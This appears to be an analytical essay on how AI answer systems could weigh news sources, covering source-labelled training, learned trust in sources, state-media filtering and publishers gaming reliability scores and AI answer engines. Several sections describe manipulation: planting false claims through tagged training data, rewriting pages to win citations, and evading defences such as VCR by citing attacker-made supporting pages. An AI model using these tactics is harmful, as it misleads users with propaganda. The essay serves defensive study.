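Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer to testing whether a model can keep different sources' claims apart. They trained models on English-language news with each article's web address, country and continent placed before the text, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. When the prompt named the country, their 3-billion-parameter model shifted toward the right answer for both countries in a pair 24.1% of the time, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without the labels. The gain was small, and the answers were ordinary local facts with no slant to detect.

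A model trained with addresses might even allow something like subtracting a house effect. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi give a formula for making an address influence the next word more strongly:

P(word without address) × [P(word with address) / P(word without address)]^γ

The resulting probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. When γ is 0, the address has no influence; when γ is 1, it has its normal influence; and higher values exaggerate it. The researchers used the formula to strengthen an influence, but a negative γ would push the model away from a source.

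Suppose that, in a sentence about Russia and Crimea, a model gives "annexed" a 60% chance and "rejoined" a 40% chance when it is shown no source address. When it is shown a Russian state outlet's address, the chances are 10% and 90%. Setting γ to −0.5 raises "annexed" to 85%, and setting it to −1 raises it to 95%. γ determines how far the correction goes, and there is no equivalent of an election result to show which value is right.

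It's also unclear how much of a source's slant remains in a model's answers when the user gives no address. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents that each followed a tag containing a false claim. They had to add ordinary examples without such claims to keep the model's other answers unchanged. So putting a label in front of propaganda may not be enough to contain its effects.

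### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024; first posted in 2023) tested whether a model would absorb more from a source that had been right before. The researchers replaced famous people's names with random aliases and gave each of two imaginary sources a random string as a tag.

In the first stage of training, the model read statements that assigned aliases, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with separate questions and answers about xyz. Each statement had one of two tags. Statements with one tag always fit the answers, and statements with the other never did. In the second stage, the model read statements about new aliases with the same tags but no questions or answers. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, they found that the model had absorbed more from statements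 with the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage showed which statements were true.

The effect was small, and the data were artificial. The effect was stronger in larger models and when the tag was a more consistent guide to accuracy. On questions that directly asked who an alias was, the model had learned more from statements with a new tag than from those with the proven reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this result, and it is awkward for anyone who wants to use the method against throwaway websites. When they combined the two stages, the model learned more from statements with the reliable tag.

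The model also has to learn which sources are reliable. Li, Cao and colleagues attributed facts to invented newspapers and varied how many other documents supported each newspaper. Their model came to prefer the newspaper that agreed with the majority, even on new facts that no other document confirmed. This is truth discovery during training, and it has the same weakness, since a publisher could make its own outlets look reliable by filling the corpus with matching stories. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of the same risk from widespread conspiracy theories.

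More recent studies have examined parts of this process without testing it on real news sources:

- *Fresh in memory* (2025) used similar data about famous people and found that a model's internal state records how recently it learned about each person. A model may thus retain some information about its training that the text itself doesn't contain.
- *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy, describes models trained with source labels as small proofs of concept, though it expects more capable ones to learn useful skills this way.
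- *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) added labels that pointed to an answer and varied how often they were right. The more reliable the labels had been in training, the more often the model followed misleading ones later.

The last result shows a cost of teaching models to trust sources. A newspaper's good record would make its rare false stories more persuasive.

### Removing a source after training

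A poll averager keeps every poll in a table. If a pollster turns out to have invented its numbers, the averager can delete that pollster's polls and recalculate the average the same day. Training combines the effects of all the documents in the model's weights, so a developer who discovers a propaganda network after training can't simply delete its contribution.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model without those pages, which would take another 1.5 million processor hours for TildeOpen. Further training on better text might weaken the slant but wouldn't undo exactly what the network had added.

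A filter or weight changes only whether and how often the model trains on an article. The developer can't subtract the article's lean before training.

### Small languages

Filtering out state media does the most harm in languages with little other text. Removing every state outlet from FineWeb would eliminate 17.8% of its Uyghur pages but hardly any English ones. Showing a model each remaining Uyghur page 1.22 times on average would make up for the lost volume. The loss of subject matter could be worse, because state outlets may have published most of what exists in Uyghur about courts, schools or local government, and repeating pages on other subjects wouldn't replace it.

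Developers could remove state outlets' political coverage and keep their reports on weather, sport and farming. They could also use state media early in training, when the model is learning the language, and exclude it from the more influential final phase. Both options take more work than a blocklist, and neither supplies the independent reporting that nobody was allowed to publish.

### The curator's own slant

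Any filter also reflects the judgment of whoever builds it. *JT-Safe* (2025) describes a safety filter that removes text about politics, along with pornography, illegal material and advertising. Such a filter could delete criticism of a government as easily as its propaganda. Legal blocklists have the same problem, because a government that controls the press can also order developers to remove its critics' writing.

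Tilde's developers justify their topic filter for Russian by pointing out that Russian law punishes people who publish views opposed to the state's, rather than by saying that the state's views are wrong. Whether the law punishes opposing views is an easier test to defend than a curator's opinion of each article, but it has to apply to every language. The developers write that text in their other languages comes from places where people can express a range of views on the same topics. That is debatable for Turkish, one of the 34 languages, which they didn't filter by topic.

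Developers can make their filtering choices easier to check by publishing the list of blocked domains, the rules for removing topics and the amount of text removed in each language. Outsiders could then check whether the list includes honest publishers. To find out how much the filter changed the model's answers, they would still need a comparison model trained without it.

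## How do publishers respond once sources are scored?

Reliability scores, house effects and ratings are all based on what a source has already published, so a strategic source can influence them by choosing what it publishes.

Publishers can easily exploit house-effect correction by exaggerating more. If a ministry reports figures 10 points too high and a system learns to subtract 10, the ministry can start reporting figures 20 points too high. If the system then learns to subtract 20, the ministry can add 30. Pollsters have little reason to do this, which is partly why their house effects stay stable enough to correct.

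### Accurate until it pays

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how people decide whether to trust an informant whose motives they don't know. Informants can only show that they are reliable through their actions, so even a hostile one has a reason to be accurate for a while. It may eventually benefit from exploiting the trust it has built. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe this as the usual pattern in such models, and exploiting the trust destroys it. In their own model, a spy leaves secret information unused for a while so that the target thinks the spy knows nothing and acts more openly.

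A publisher can also build trust and exploit it at the same time. Suppose an honest source makes 100 claims and gets five wrong at random. A strategic source also makes 100 claims, ten of them about a border dispute. It lies in five of those ten, where lying benefits it, and gets its other 95 claims, all minor, right. The table shows three ways to score the two sources. The last column adds 90 accurate but trivial stories about the border.

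| Scoring method | Honest source, on average | Strategic source | Strategic source after 90 more stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims count equally | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Only claims about the border count | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Each of the five claims that pay counts as 20 | 95% | 49% | 65% |

Scoring by subject exposes the strategic source until it publishes enough filler on the same subject. Scoring by stakes is harder to beat, because the source would need about 1,800 accurate minor claims to get back to 95%. But the system has to guess which claims matter to the publisher.

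Narrower scores are also noisier. Two or more of the honest source's five errors would fall among any given ten claims about 8% of the time. A system that distrusted every source scoring below 90% on a subject would therefore sometimes penalize honest ones.

A system can also use stakes to choose which claims to check. If it checks ten of the strategic source's 100 claims at random, it misses all five lies 58% of the time. If it checks the ten with the most at stake, it finds all five, provided that someone can determine whether those claims are true.

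In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) extended Sobel's model to informants whose own information is unreliable. Because the public can't easily tell a lie from an honest mistake, an opportunistic informant can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suppose honest sources get 5% of important stories wrong and a strategic source lies in 10% of them. Two false stories out of 20 raise the odds that a source is strategic by a factor of only 1.5. If the strategic source lied half the time, ten false stories out of 20 would raise those odds about 16 million times. Scoring therefore helps somewhat even against a source that understands it, because the source has to lie less often to avoid detection. But a high score also makes each remaining lie more effective, because the system gives that source's stories more weight.

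### What opposed sources can reveal

Other sources can sometimes expose a lie that a score would miss. How much they help depends on what they want readers to believe.

When only one interested party publishes, readers learn little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed sender with its own interests will, in effect, report only a range that contains the truth. In a standard version of the model, a ministry knows its approval rating, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and always wants readers to believe a figure 10 points higher. Readers who know this won't believe an exact figure. The ministry can credibly tell them only whether the rating is above or below 30.

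Readers then assume the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. If the true figure is 30, the ministry wants them to believe 40. Because 40 is equally far from 15 and 65, the ministry gains nothing by naming the wrong range.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, a debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth. By contrast, the formula for the effective number of sources usually gives some value to a second source that leans the same way.

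Suppose an inspector tested ten sprinklers in the factory that later burned, and four failed. The owner and the union both have the results, and each can omit some but can't forge any. The owner publishes the six passes and the union publishes the four failures, so someone who reads both has the full record. If the owner runs five websites and the union has none, the reader sees the same six passes five times.

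Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) proved a more general result for sources that choose what to investigate and can't falsify what they find. In their model, adding competitors can't reduce the information revealed, but in some models with other assumptions it does. *Competition in Persuasion*, by Wu and Ye, describes a laboratory experiment in which two competing senders who reported publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than a single sender.

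Sources with opposed interests can also be useful on different parts of a question. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a question has several dimensions, two or more sources can generally reveal everything, however far their interests are from the reader's. The reader relies on each source only in a direction where that source's interests match the reader's.

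Battaglini's 1999 draft of the paper gives the example of the 1977 US House debate on the Clean Air Act. Environmental groups supplied evidence about health and said almost nothing about jobs, while their opponents argued almost entirely about jobs. Lawmakers learned a good deal from the two sides together.

The draft's model assumes that the experts know the truth and that the decision maker knows what each expert wants. A language model that reads ten passages without their owners' names doesn't know what each owner wants. Pooling rival governments' articles about disputed territories didn't make models' answers more accurate, so retrieving both sides isn't enough. A system could also search for a reply from whoever a claim would hurt most. In the case of the Chinese cargo plane that supposedly flew to Iran, that search would have found the airline's denial.

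### Publishers that write for the search engine

Four papers from June to September 2026 model how publishers adapt to search and AI answers. None tests its method on a deployed search product.

*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) studies search engines that try to show varied results. Its model covers ranked lists, not written answers. Each publisher has one page, knows the ranking rule and edits the page to gain more from its position. An outcome is stable if no publisher can gain by changing only its own page.

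One common ranking method is meant to increase variety by rewarding pages for covering aspects of a question that higher-ranked pages miss. But when the aspects are spread evenly around an average, every publisher does best by writing the same page. Another method penalises pages for resembling higher-ranked ones. Two publishers then settle on different pages, but with three there may be no stable outcome, and they could keep rewriting indefinitely.

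Reinman and colleagues propose ranking each page by how much it would add for a user who has already seen the pages above it. This guarantees a stable outcome, although the pages may still be identical if the measure of benefit rewards coverage instead of novelty. These mathematical results assume that publishers' edits never make a page worse, and they don't cover a publisher that adds false claims to stand out.

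Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, modelled systems that write an answer and cite sources. A publisher's payoff is

share of citations − λ × distance from its original page

where λ is the cost of departing from what it first wanted to publish. The answer is a weighted average of the closest pages and the model's own knowledge. A publisher's edits can therefore shift the answer that determines which pages count as relevant.

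If the engine cites only the page closest to the answer, there may be no stable outcome, and in simulations publishers almost never stopped editing. Dekel and colleagues proved that publishers always settle if the engine uses every page and a page's citations fall linearly with its distance from the answer. Publishers are no longer guaranteed to settle when the engine reads only the top few pages, as most retrieval systems do.

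Stability also doesn't guarantee quality. Citing only the closest page usually gave users more relevant answers, except when the engine relied entirely on publishers' pages. The main simulations had five publishers with full information and represented each page as two numbers. Relevance in this model means closeness to the question, so a false page can be perfectly relevant.

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, tried to make useful content get more citations than manipulation. In their simulations, publishers see the engine's current defence and rewrite their pages to get more citations, and the engine then updates its defence. When the defence was an ordinary warning against manipulation, publishers filled their pages with unsupported claims over five rounds of rewriting.

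Xu and colleagues argue that penalties alone give publishers no profitable way to improve. Their method, VCR, also gives credit for checkable facts:

final suspicion = suspicion from manipulative edits − credit for supported facts

A page about earbuds earns credit for making the battery life, sweat resistance and weight easier to find, but none for adding "expert-recommended". The engine then ranks less suspicious pages higher. A cap limits the credit for any one rewrite.

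Their main result is that VCR beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points on a combined score. This score adds the share of a manipulated page's visibility that the defence removes to the change in the publisher's visibility compared with no manipulation. The sum has an odd property. Suppose manipulation raises a page's visibility from 20 to 25:

| What the defence does | Visibility afterwards | Share removed | Change for the publisher | Combined score |
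|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 0% | +25% | 25 |
| Exactly reverses the gain | 20 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Removes the page | 0 | 100% | −100% | 0 |

Doing nothing scores higher than exactly undoing the manipulation. This doesn't explain away the result, because publishers in the simulations adapted differently to each defence, but I'd give more weight to the direct ratings of quality. Those show small gains. A language model rated the rewritten pages 0.760 on average under VCR and 0.741 under the next-best defence, and rated the answers 0.520 and 0.515 respectively.

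VCR checks a rewritten page against its earlier version. When Xu and colleagues let it check against a supporting page the attacker had created instead, it missed many invented claims. The earlier version is harder to tamper with afterwards, but it may also be false, so a propagandist whose first version contained a lie could earn credit for making the lie more prominent. New pages earn no credit, which guards against throwaway sites but puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

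Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, built a defence called GEO Defender. They took ten pages for each question and used one of seven optimization methods to rewrite a single page without changing its facts. They trained a reranker to place original pages above rewritten ones, and gave the language model written guidance drawn from earlier successes and failures. The share of answers that used the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, averaged over five recent models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Use of the other pages didn't fall.

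A simple warning to scrutinise sources reduced the rate only to 47.0% and made GPT-5.5 use the honest pages much less. GEO Defender worked against four rewriting methods that Li and colleagues hadn't used to build it, but none of the attackers knew about the defence or adapted to it.

It's also unclear whether 6.2% is the right target. The rewritten pages were as accurate as the originals, and with five of ten pages reaching the model, answers would probably have used many of the originals anyway. An ideal defence would remove only the advantage gained by rewriting. Li and colleagues distinguish manipulation from legitimate optimization by intent, which a reranker can't detect, so a charity that hired an agency to tidy its pages could be demoted along with a fraudulent site.

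All four papers assume that publishers want visibility. A strategic publisher also wants readers to believe something, and may accept fewer citations rather than change its message. VCR would reward such a publisher for prominently presenting true facts that favour it, even if it left out all the true facts that don't.

### What could do the work of an election result?

An election tests pollsters on the figure their readers care about, on a date the pollsters don't choose. A pollster also has to sell its next poll under the same name. Both conditions make it hard for a pollster to build a good record on trivial questions and then use that record to mislead readers on important ones.

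Pollsters' scores cover only polls taken shortly before a vote, so a firm could favor one side all summer and return to the average in the final week. Pollsters can also protect their scores by herding, which means keeping their results close to those of other polls. Disclosure rules help with some of what scoring misses. The British Polling Council, for example, requires its members to publish who commissioned a poll, the questions and the sample size.

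A web publisher that cares only about money will lie when the gain exceeds the chance of being caught times the resulting loss. If it has a 20% chance of being caught and would lose a website worth €5,000, any lie that earns more than €1,000 is worthwhile. Several kinds of cost could change that calculation.

A publisher that has to use its real name has more to lose from a bad record, because it can't start again with a clean one. A system could give more weight to sites that prove which company or person runs them. It shouldn't exclude the others, since exiled journalists and whistleblowers may have good reasons to hide their names, but it could limit the combined weight of all unidentified sites.

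**Domain age** is a weaker barrier. A domain costs roughly $10 a year, so a publisher can age 100 of them at once for about $1,000 a year. It can also place its text on someone else's old site, the tactic that worked best in Guerra and colleagues' experiment with planted pages. An age requirement would mainly help with sudden events, when a publisher has no time to age new domains.

**Liability for undisclosed advertising** can extend to the company that benefits. Fining a promotional account with nine followers achieves little, because its owner can open another. The client is easier to hold liable because it has assets and a product to sell, and it appears in every article it pays for. But a regulator has to prove that the client paid. Otherwise, competitors could get it fined by buying fake promotions. If the client is a foreign ministry, it is also unlikely to pay the fine.

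China's experience in 2026 suggests that publicity alone isn't enough to curb paid placement. The network that Tang and colleagues traced had as many active accounts after state television exposed the practice as before. The regulator's bulletin around September came too late for their data to show whether it reduced the volume.

**Disclosure of funding**, unlike a low reliability score, shows a system which way a publisher probably leans. Publishers with something to hide will disclose their funding only if staying silent hurts them more, as it does for the Trafalgar Group in Silver Bulletin's average. An AI system could similarly require independent support for claims from sites that don't say who funds them. This wouldn't deter a front group from naming a false funder unless lying about funding carried a separate penalty.
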